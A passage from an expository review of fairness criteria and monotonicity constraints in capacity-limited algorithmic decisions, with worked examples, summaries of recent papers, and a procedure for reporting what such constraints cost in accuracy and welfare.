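EU law allows some positive action. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice let a public employer prefer women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented, as long as it considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. A lower hiring cut-off for one sex resembles the rule rejected in *Abrahamsson*, while a preference among applicants who tie at the cut-off is closer to the one allowed in *Marschall*. These rulings concern jobs, so they do not settle what a lender or housing agency may do. EU data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin or health,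 which can make it hard even to measure a gap between groups.

### A test of fairness rules at 25% capacity

Because of such laws, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, use one cut-off for everybody. They calculate one cut-off that fills the available places and another that minimises a weighted sum of missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups, then apply the higher one. They tested this on data about income, reoffending and diabetes, with room to accept 25% of people. They compared it with statistical parity, which they call demographic parity, and with equalised odds, which requires acceptance rates to be equal across groups among qualified people and among unqualified people.

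The table gives recall, the share of qualified people (or, for the medical and criminal data, high-risk people) whom each rule selected. The share of all people selected is in brackets.

| Data | Singh and colleagues' cut-off | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70.2% (25%) | 26.0% (25%) | 18.1% (17.2%) |
| Reoffending | 40.9% (25%) | 24.5% (25%) | 7.5% (8.0%) |
| Diabetes | 43.5% (25%) | 24.0% (25%) | 0.6% (0.9%) |

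Selecting a quarter of people at random would give a recall of about 25%, so equalised odds appears to make the scores useless. Demographic parity looks even worse, with a recall of 0.6% on the diabetes data. Singh and colleagues conclude that strict fairness rules often cancel out the information in a score when capacity is tight.

The results do not support that conclusion. Singh and colleagues call the two fairness rules heuristics and do not explain how they built them. On the diabetes data, the demographic parity rule filled less than 4% of the available places. Parity does not require leaving places empty, since an agency could have selected the top 25% of each group. The few people the rule did select were also less likely to be high-risk than people chosen at random.

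Equalised odds does not require near-random decisions either. Suppose a quarter of the people in each of two groups are qualified. A cut-off in the first group accepts 50% of the qualified people and 20% of the rest, and one in the second group accepts 40% and 20%. The agency can apply the first cut-off to a random two thirds of the first group and give everyone else in that group a 20% chance of acceptance. Both groups then have acceptance rates of 40% for qualified people and 20% for the rest. The rule accepts exactly 25% of people and has a recall of 40%, well above the 25% expected by chance. The lottery still wastes some information about the first group, so equalised odds does reduce performance, but by much less than in the table.

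The experiment shows that a single cut-off can do little for fairness. If the model is fixed and the places are full, the agency can't lower the cut-off, and raising it leaves places empty. The capacity limit determined the cut-off in about 81% of the 9,000 configurations tested, and in those cases the weight on fairness had no effect. On the reoffending data, raising that weight from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the gap in recall between racial groups from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but overall recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

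### When one group has better records

Statistical parity counts places, but an agency may care more about how many qualified people from each group get a place. Max-min fairness divides that number by the size of the group and makes the result as high as possible for the group where it is lowest. No other rule can do better for every group at once, because that would raise the lowest result, which is already as high as possible. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study what max-min fairness requires when an organisation knows more about one group than another.

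Suppose 500 established residents and 500 newcomers apply for 100 places, and 200 people in each group are qualified. The residents have long records, and based on those records, 100 of them each have a 90% chance of being qualified. The newcomers have almost no records, so each gets a score of 40%.

| Rule | Places for residents | Places for newcomers | Qualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
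| Highest scores first | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Statistical parity | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Max-min fairness | 31 | 69 | 55 |

Under max-min fairness, about 28 qualified people get in from each group. Since the groups have equal numbers of qualified people, this also satisfies equal opportunity. Newcomers need more than twice as many places as residents to get the same number of qualified people in, because 60% of their places go to unqualified people.

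This is an example of a general theorem. Let p(x) be the score. Group 1 has tail dominance over group 2 above a level t₀ if

P(p(X) > r | group 1) ≥ P(p(X) > r | group 2) for every r ≥ t₀.

In other words, however high the agency sets the bar above t₀, at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 2 clears it. The theorem assumes that the scores are accurate within each group, that either group alone has enough people at or above t₀ to fill all the places, and that extra places would always let in more qualified people. Any rule with group cut-offs that satisfies max-min fairness must then accept at least as large a share of group 2 as of group 1. If the acceptance rates were equal, the share of members who are both qualified and accepted would be at least as large in group 1, so equalising those shares can only move places towards group 2. With limited places and a gap in information,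 max-min fairness can therefore require a higher acceptance rate for group 2, whereas statistical parity requires equal rates.

Max-min fairness can greatly reduce the number of qualified people accepted. Suppose there are 10,000 residents and 10,000 newcomers, with 100 qualified people in each group. The residents' records identify all 100 exactly, while the newcomers' records contain no information. With 100 places, choosing the highest scores accepts 100 qualified people. Max-min fairness gives 99 places to newcomers and one to a resident, and accepts about two qualified people in total. The ratio between these totals would be larger if qualified people were rarer, and Bachmat and Livni Navon show that it has no upper limit.

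They propose two compromises. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of each group's success rate, weighted by group size. With two equal groups, it keeps at least half of the best possible total, apart from any error in the scores. "Achievable" equal opportunity compares the number of qualified people accepted from each group with the number that would be accepted if that group received every place. With m groups, it keeps at least 1/m of the best total. In both examples here, these rules split the places equally, so they accept 65 qualified people in the first and about 50 in the second.

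Better information may help more than any of these rules. If an interview could identify qualified newcomers as accurately as the records identify qualified residents, an equal split in the first example would accept 90 qualified people and satisfy all the criteria.

### Judging rules by their results

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to fixing any parity rule in advance. In their main example, diabetes screening, a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. That cut-off would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of both, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Parity would harm members of both groups, because some Asian Americans would miss a worthwhile test and some White Americans would have an unnecessary one.

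This example has no capacity limit. The argument is weaker when places are scarce, because people who would benefit compete for them, and moving a place from one person to another harms the first and helps the second. In the earlier example, group B gains 300 units under parity with separate cut-offs, so it is not worse off.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that statistical parity can be efficient under a capacity limit. With two groups, the agency chooses two cut-offs. The number of places provides one equation and parity provides another, so both can hold without wasting any benefit. Equalised odds adds two equations, and two cut-offs can rarely satisfy three. The agency then has to depart from cut-offs, for instance by adding a lottery as above, and some other rule will better serve all its goals, such as admitting strong students and admitting more students from a disadvantaged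 group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants, under mild conditions. Some applicants, or even a whole group, may still prefer the equalised-odds rule.

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) develop the outcome-based view for a programme that gives people rides to court, where missing a date can lead to arrest and jail. They used records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that everyone who got a ride would appear. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If a budget of $50,000 a year went where it prevented the most missed dates per dollar, average spending would be $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

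Equal spending would close that gap but pay for fewer rides. Suppose a ride costs $10 for the nearer group and $20 for a farther group of the same size, and each ride raises the chance of appearing by 25 percentage points. Spending $1,000 on the nearer group alone buys 100 rides and adds 25 appearances. Splitting it equally buys 50 rides for the nearer group and 25 for the farther one, which adds about 19 appearances, including about 6 in the farther group that would not otherwise happen.

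Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think people should decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. They asked 297 Americans to choose among five ways of dividing a ride budget between Black and White clients in an invented county. Most would accept fewer total appearances to spend more on Black clients, who lived farther away. Answers varied widely, but both Democrats and Republicans on average preferred roughly equal spending. In this survey, asking people about outcomes led to nearly the same policy as the parity rule the method is meant to replace.

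Once an agency knows what people prefer, it can solve a linear program that maximises total benefit minus a penalty for the gap between groups. In the earlier example with 300 places, parity closes a gap of 25 percentage points but reduces total benefit by 60 units, or 2.4 units per point. An agency should choose parity if it values a one-point reduction in the gap at more than 2.4 units, and keep the single cut-off if it values it at less.

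*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) recommends instead that the agency first find all the rules that cannot be improved for one group without harming the other, then choose the fairest of them. This would exclude the lottery in the earlier example if separate cut-offs were available. The paper also warns that maximising welfare under a fairness constraint can harm both groups, because the constraint can rule out every efficient rule.

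### A score can rank people wrongly within a group

These criteria all compare groups, so a rule can satisfy them and still choose the wrong people within a group. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that this can happen even with a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the people who score 0.4 are qualified. A score can be calibrated for all applicants together without being calibrated for men and women separately.

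Suppose a score sorts applicants into three equally large bins, and each bin contains equal numbers from two groups.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share qualified, group 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share qualified, group 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each score is the average of the two shares below it, so the score is calibrated. An employer that shortlists bins 2 and 3 accepts people from group 1 who have a 20% chance of being qualified and rejects others from that group who have a 40% chance. If it shortlists only bin 3, it makes a similar mistake in group 2. Setting a different cut-off for each group would not correct the order within either group.

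Within-group monotonicity rules this out. For every group z and any two scores a < b that occur in that group, it requires

P(qualified | score a, group z) ≤ P(qualified | score b, group z).

Okati and colleagues repair a score by merging bins. Everyone in a merged bin gets the same score, which is the share of people in that bin who are qualified, so the new score is still calibrated. They merge only neighbouring bins, so nobody overtakes a person who used to score higher, and they try to keep as many bins as possible.

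The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which works so well for isotonic regression, can merge too much here. Starting from the lowest bin, it finds that group 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and merges bins 1 and 2. The shares become 0.3 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2. Group 2 then falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in bin 3, so the algorithm merges all three bins and the score no longer distinguishes between anybody. Merging bins 2 and 3 instead gives:

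| | Bin 1 | Bins 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both groups now rise, and the score still has two levels. With several groups, the best correction for a fall may be to merge the higher bin with the one above it, but the algorithm never tries that merge when it fixes the fall.

Okati and colleagues find the best solution with dynamic programming, which builds it up from solutions to smaller problems. For every possible last bin, the method stores the largest number of bins that can come before it without a violation. In the example:

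1. Bin 1 can stand alone.
2. Bin 2 cannot follow bin 1, because group 1 would fall. Bins 1 and 2 can merge.
3. Bin 3 cannot follow the merged bins 1 and 2, because group 2 would fall.
4. Bins 2 and 3 together can follow bin 1, which gives two bins.
5. Merging all three gives only one bin, so the solution in step 4 is best.

Computing time grows with the cube of the number of bins, which is manageable because there are rarely more than a few dozen. An employer can also keep more bins by allowing small violations, for example of up to two percentage points.

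The repair makes shortlists longer. With 100 applicants in each bin, an employer that wants 50 qualified people on average could shortlist the 100 people in bin 3 before the repair. After the best repair, it needs about 111 people from the upper bin, and it would need 125 if all the bins were merged. Okati and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of a poor score from applicants to the employer, who has to interview more people.

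A stricter alternative is calibration within each group, where a score of 0.4 would mean a 40% chance of being qualified for members of every group. This implies within-group monotonicity, but merging bins often cannot achieve such calibration. In the example, no merging makes the groups agree in every bin. Even merging everything into one bin fails, because about 47% of group 1 and 33% of group 2 are qualified overall.

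### How often this happens

Okati and colleagues tested the repair on American census data on about 3.2 million people, with employment standing in for qualification. They trained a model on 100,000 people and used another 50,000 to form the bins and estimate the share qualified in each group. They counted a person as exposed if, within that person's group, some higher-scoring bin had a lower share of qualified people, because a cut-off between the two bins would then treat that person unfairly.

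With 15 bins, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were exposed, compared with almost nobody born in the United States. Finer scores exposed more people. Across the whole population, fewer than 5% were exposed with ten bins or fewer, and more than 12% with 40.

Some of these reversals may be noise. If one person in 15 were a non-citizen, each of the 15 bins would contain about 220 non-citizens. In a bin that size, an estimated share of 50% would have a standard error of more than three percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar bins by chance. Noise would also help explain why small groups and fine scores had the most violations. Before merging bins, an employer should check whether the reversals reappear in a second sample.

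In this experiment, Okati and colleagues drew 100 pools of 100 people and made the shortest lists expected to contain at least five qualified people. Lists from the repaired score were only slightly longer than those from the original score, and shorter than those produced by pool-adjacent-violators or by approximate calibration within groups.

They leave open how within-group monotonicity interacts with fairness between groups. In the three-bin example, the repair narrows the gap between groups. If the employer can shortlist a third of applicants, using the original score means selecting bin 3, which contains 57% of the qualified people in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2. After the repair, the employer fills the same number of places by lottery from the upper bin, which shortlists 36% and 40% of them. In other populations, the repair could widen the gap.

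The repair has a practical advantage where the law limits the use of group membership. The employer needs to know people's groups to check and merge the bins, but can then apply the same score and cut-off to every applicant without asking which group they belong to.

### Separate cut-offs and a person's own record

Neither parity nor within-group monotonicity guarantees that improving one's record never hurts. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for each year of work experience, and the cut-off is 60 for one group and 50 for another. If the groups are two regions, the rule remains monotone in experience, because an extra year raises the applicant's score and doesn't change their cut-off.

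If experience also determines the group, separate cut-offs can break monotonicity, just as separate score adjustments can. Suppose the agency sets a cut-off of 50 for people with less than five years of experience and 60 for everyone else. An applicant with four years and a score of 54 gets a place. With a fifth year, the applicant's score rises to 56, but the cut-off rises to 60, so the agency refuses them.

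To prevent this, the score minus the applicable cut-off must never fall when the constrained input rises. Here the score would have to jump by at least 10 points at five years. It is usually simpler to define groups by something other than the constrained inputs. If a constrained input must also define the groups, parity may conflict with the constraint, depending on which group needs the lower cut-off. For example, if poverty may only help an applicant, a lower cut-off for poorer people is consistent with the constraint, but a lower cut-off for richer people violates it unless the score makes up the difference.

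Merging neighbouring bins avoids this problem because the repaired score never reverses the original order. If the original score was monotone in experience, the repaired one is too. An agency can therefore repair the score first and then set separate cut-offs, but merging leaves fewer distinct scores, so the agency will have to fill more places by lottery.

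## Measuring what the limits cost

An organisation can find how much a limit reduces performance by training one rule with the limit and one without it, then comparing the results. The comparison is easy to run but hard to interpret, because a limit changes both which rules are available and how reliably finite data can identify the best of them.

### Two sources of loss

Let V(π) be the welfare that a rule π delivers, V* the welfare of the best rule overall, V_F the welfare of the best rule in the allowed class, and π̂ the rule that training produces. The total loss splits into two parts:

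V* − V(π̂) = (V* − V_F) + (V_F − V(π̂)).

The first part, the approximation loss, is the shortfall that would remain even with unlimited data, because no rule in the allowed class does better. The second, the estimation loss, is the further shortfall that arises when training on limited data picks a worse rule from that class. A constraint removes rules from the class, so it raises the approximation loss or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the estimation loss, because fewer bad rules remain that could look best by chance.

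Suppose 100 needier and 100 less needy people apply for 100 places, and the average gain in one group is 1 unit higher than in the other. The agency runs a trial with n people, divided equally between the two groups and between treatment and no treatment. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the estimated difference between the groups' gains has a standard error of 40/√n. Under an unconstrained rule, the agency gives every place to the group with the higher estimate. Under a monotone rule, it does this only if the needier group has the higher estimate, and otherwise holds a lottery among all 200 people. Choosing the wrong group loses 100 units, and a lottery loses 50. The table gives the average loss.

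| Trial participants | No constraint | Constraint, needier people gain more | Constraint, needier people gain less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| 400 | 31 | 15 | 65 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 8 | 58 |
| 6,400 | 2 | 1 | 51 |

When needier people gain more, the constraint adds no approximation loss and halves the estimation loss, which reduces the total loss by 20 units in the trial with 100 participants and by 1 unit in the trial with 6,400. When needier people gain less, the constraint still halves the estimation loss but adds an approximation loss of 50 units, so the total loss increases by 30 units in the smaller trial and 49 in the larger one.

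Pooling out-of-order estimates reduces their mean squared error if the true reversal is smaller than about 0.84 standard errors, even though the constraint is false. With 100 or 400 participants, the false constraint in this example would therefore make the estimated gains more accurate on average but the decisions worse.

### A ceiling on the cost of monotonicity

A rule that ignores an input doesn't change when that input rises, so the rule is monotone in that input. The best monotone rule is therefore at least as good as the best rule that ignores the constrained inputs. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, uses this argument to prove that the approximation loss from a constraint lies between zero and the loss from dropping the constrained inputs. In the example above, ignoring need means holding a lottery, which loses 50 units. The false constraint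 also loses 50 units, the maximum possible under this bound.

How much accuracy a constraint removes depends heavily on the model's other inputs. Kriuk predicted the severity of 26,681 wildfires, constrained the effects of four weather inputs, and measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every severity class equal weight. With random splits, the constraints lowered macro-F1 by 0.047 when the model also had each fire's coordinates, and by 0.347 when it did not, because the coordinates contained much of the same information as the weather. A lender that constrains income but leaves occupation and postcode free may likewise lose little accuracy because those inputs can substitute for income, so a small loss is weak evidence that the constraint's direction is right.

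Kriuk's figures come from one dataset and one random seed. The ceiling is a mathematical result about the best rules in each class, but a trained model can exceed it because of estimation error.

### Measured effects on accuracy

In 2020, Wang and Gupta reported results with and without constraints on three datasets. Constraining grades and LSAT scores changed test accuracy on the law school data from 94.89% to 94.97%. On the Taiwanese credit data with 24 inputs, six constraints lowered test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. On the DonorsChoose data, the AUC was 0.746 with and without constraints. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

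Wang and Gupta attribute the drop on the credit data to the randomness of the sample, since training accuracy barely changed. But the drop was 1.16 percentage points, or about 70 people in a test set of 6,000. Even if the two models disagreed on 10% of the test cases, random variation in the test set would typically change the difference in their accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Repeating the experiment on other splits of the data would have shown whether the drop was specific to this one.

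*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) made a broader comparison of constrained and unconstrained models, using three boosting libraries and five credit datasets. It searched equally large sets of tuning options for both. The table gives relative losses averaged across the libraries. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so an increase is a loss.

| Data | Training records | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
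|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The German data had only 300 test records, and the 95% intervals for all three libraries included zero. One library's AUC was 0.5% higher with the constraints. Each dataset had only one split into training and test records, so the intervals reflect the choice of test records but not how much the models would change with different training data.

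The benchmark suggests that constraints reduce AUC more when they cover many inputs and the sample is of moderate size. The two-part split suggests another explanation for the Polish result, that some of the 41 directions may have been wrong. True constraints should help most when data are scarce, but here they caused a substantial loss with 7,352 records. Deliberately reversing the directions made the loss in AUC on the Polish data only 1.6 times as large, while on Give Me Some Credit the loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%.

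A guarantee that covers every input can reduce performance more, because the model then has to drop inputs with no defensible direction. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, studied 458,913 American Express customers with 188 inputs, of which 87 could be given a direction. Keeping only those 87, all constrained, lowered the performance score by about 0.014 from 0.783. This drop combines the effect of the constraints with the effect of losing 101 inputs. In a related test, leaving out the volatility of each payment measure lowered the score by between 0.009 and 0.010 across six combinations of random seeds. Volatility helps predict default, but a higher balance in one month can raise or lower volatility.

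The constraints did remove many reversals. When Tan raised inputs to the unconstrained model one at a time, the score moved in the wrong direction in 9% to 15% of cases.

The best-documented comparison on health data showed no measurable loss. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. They constrained seven of a boosted-tree model's 18 inputs, including tumour stage and age, and evaluated it on 50 test sets from repeated cross-validation. The average AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them. The constrained model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across test sets, about ten times the difference between the models. The test sets reuse the same patients, so they contain much less information than 50 independent samples would.

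There is less evidence about how much accuracy neural networks lose under the constraint. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests a design that places a learned curve on every connection. On data generated from monotone functions with four inputs, the median mean squared error over 21 splits was 0.01 with the constraint and 105 without it. The correct outputs all lay between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network had failed completely, so the comparison shows little about the constraint's benefit over a well-trained network. On Tan's simulated data, also from monotone processes, the constraint lowered AUC by less than 0.0017.

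Many benchmarks for monotone networks compare only monotone models, so they cannot measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy. In the comparison by Sartor and colleagues, accuracy in predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data ranged from 67.8% to 69.5%, with most spreads between 0.1 and 0.3 points. On heart disease, it ranged from 75% to 94%, with spreads of up to 4 points. The choice of monotone method can evidently affect accuracy more than many of the measured losses from the constraint, and a poor choice could make monotonicity itself appear to reduce accuracy substantially.

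Tan also questions whether the unconstrained model is always the right comparison. If a lender already uses monotone summaries of past payments and constrained trees, a new monotone model should be compared with that system. The unconstrained model is still useful for deciding whether to impose the constraint.

### Why test accuracy can mislead

Biased labels, such as those from the CV reviewers described earlier, make a biased rule look more accurate than it is, and the effect can be large. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants with long experience are suitable for a job, but reviewers wrongly mark 150 of the 600 as unsuitable. A rule that rejects all 1,000 agrees with 550 labels, while one that accepts them all agrees with 450. A constraint that replaces the first rule with the second appears to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points among these applicants, but it raises the number of correct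 decisions from 400 to 600.

Accurate labels can also mislead, as in the pneumonia records. In the bladder cancer trial, the disease returned in 45% of patients with tumours at the earliest stage but only 28% of those at the next stage. Abbas and colleagues think more aggressive treatment of advanced tumours is the most likely reason, although they could not fully separate the effects of treatment and severity. When they changed each patient's stage to the next worse one and left everything else unchanged, the unconstrained model predicted a lower risk in 74% of cases.

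The constrained model removed this reversal by making almost no use of tumour stage, and recovered its accuracy from the other inputs. As a result, two models that used stage very differently had nearly the same AUC. Checks on whether predicted risks matched observed frequencies did not reveal the problem either, and the reversal remained after Abbas and colleagues corrected the predicted probabilities.

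Test accuracy also gives little weight to rare cases. In Wang and Gupta's credit experiment, people three or more months behind on a bill made up about 0.6% of the training records. If the test set has the same proportion, classifying all of them correctly instead of incorrectly raises accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. A reversal that barely changes average accuracy may still matter a great deal to an applicant in this group.

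Overall accuracy also counts all the decisions far from the cut-off, which can hide a loss among the people selected. Suppose an agency selects 500 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those selected are qualified. A constraint then replaces 100 of the 500 with other applicants. Sixty of the people removed are qualified, compared with 40 of their replacements. The number of qualified people selected falls from 300 to 280, about 7%, while overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points.

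The Polish bankruptcy results show a similar contrast. For XGBoost, the constraints reduced AUC by 2.3% but the area under the precision-recall curve by 14.8%. The second measure averages the share of correct selections as the list gets longer, so it depends much more on which firms are near the top. A bank that could investigate only a few firms should pay more attention to the second figure or, better still, calculate the result for the number it can investigate.

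### More places or better predictions

The loss from a capacity limit is the welfare forgone when the agency has to refuse people who would gain. In the running example, unlimited places would deliver 4,000 units and 500 places deliver at most 2,750, so the limit loses 1,250 units even if the agency knows every benefit exactly. Ranking errors add to this loss. The agency can reduce the loss from the limit by buying more places, or the loss from ranking errors by improving its predictions.

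Juan Perdomo compared these options in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023). A simple model shows how such a comparison works. Suppose benefits follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the score also follows a bell curve, and the correlation between score and benefit is r. If the agency accepts the top share κ, its welfare per applicant is

κm + s · r · φ(z),

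where z is the cut-off in standard deviations of the score and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. The first term is what a lottery would deliver, and the second is what the score adds. The next place is worth m + s · r · z.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places, with m = 2, s = 2 and r = 0.3. The cut-off is at z = 1.28, where φ(z) is 0.175. A lottery would deliver 2,000 units, and selecting by score adds 1,053. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 adds another 351. One more place would add about 2.8 units, so adding about 128 places would produce the same gain. The agency should improve the model only if that costs less than adding those places.

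If the programme helps some people and harms others so that the average benefit is zero, better predictions still add 351 units, but matching that gain would now take about 508 places. Choosing the right people is worth more when treating a random person achieves little.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied programmes that aim to reach the people in greatest need, using long-term unemployment in Germany as a case. Their prediction-access ratio is the gain from slightly more capacity divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. Adding places is the better investment when this ratio exceeds the cost of the extra capacity divided by the cost of the better prediction. In their model, better prediction is most valuable when the existing score explains either very little or nearly all of the variation in need. Between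 these extremes, extra capacity is often the better investment. Reaching the neediest is a different goal from maximising total benefit, so an agency has to choose its goal before it calculates the ratio.

The same calculation can express the loss from a monotonicity constraint as a number of places. If the constraint lowers the correlation in the first example from 0.30 to 0.29, the loss is about 35 units, equivalent to 13 of the 1,000 places. Managers may find this easier to judge than a change in AUC.

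### Fairness adjustments with a fixed number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, each of which could help only a limited number of people. They kept the total number of places fixed and chose separate cut-offs for different groups to bring the groups' recall closer together. Disparities fell substantially, while precision among the people selected barely changed.

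Such a small loss is plausible if people near the cut-off are similar in every group. Suppose an agency moves 40 of its 500 places from one group to another. If 48% of the people who lose a place are in need, compared with 45% of those who gain one, the programme reaches about one fewer person in need. If the figures are 70% and 20%, it reaches 20 fewer. The loss depends on how many places move and how much the people at the two cut-offs differ in need, and a large overall gap between the groups does not determine either.

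Bachmat and Livni Navon's example of residents and newcomers shows a limit of this finding, because the two groups' records differ so much in quality. Singh and colleagues reported poor results at 25% capacity, but these are weaker evidence against it because the fairness rules they tested were flawed.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how many of the people selected were in need, not how much those people gained. An agency that wants to know how much the limits reduce welfare still has to estimate the benefits to people on both sides of each cut-off.

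### A procedure for reporting the cost

1. **State the setting.** Give the number of places, the constrained inputs and their directions, the free inputs, and how the data were divided. The cost of the same constraint can change when any of these changes.

2. **Check whether the data can reveal a cost.** Train the model once with all inputs and once without those to be constrained. If the difference is within the noise, the experiment cannot measure the cost of the constraint reliably. Kriuk estimates the noise from comparisons where theory says one model cannot be worse than another. In the wildfire data, such comparisons came out the wrong way by up to 0.022.

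3. **Train the same model with and without each limit.** For monotonicity and capacity, this means four versions: neither limit, each one alone, and both. Use the same inputs and the same amount of tuning. The fourth version is necessary because monotonicity may cost nothing with unlimited places and a lot with 500, as in the running example.

4. **Repeat the comparison.** Use many splits and random seeds, and report the average difference within each split along with its spread. If the rule will serve later applicants or new sites, test it on later records or on sites left out of training. Repeated splits of one dataset cannot show how results would vary in another population.

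5. **Report results at the operating capacity.** Give the number of qualified people selected or, if trial data allow it, the total benefit. Add the results for slightly more and slightly fewer places, since the number may change.

6. **Count the decisions that change.** If two rules fill the same 500 places and differ in 40 of them, they cannot differ by more than 40 in the number of qualified people selected. New labels are most useful for the 40 people each rule selects and the other does not. Even then, the difference between their shares of qualified people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a single batch can reveal only a large loss.

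7. **Describe who is affected.** Compare the people who gain places with those who lose them by group, by region and by the values of the constrained inputs. A small total can conceal losses concentrated in one place.

8. **Report what the limit achieves.** For monotonicity, test how often the unconstrained model moves in the wrong direction. Abbas and colleagues moved each patient to the next worse value that occurred in their data, which keeps each individual value realistic, although the combination may not be. Report this rate separately from the cost, because a model can have many reversals that are cheap to remove.
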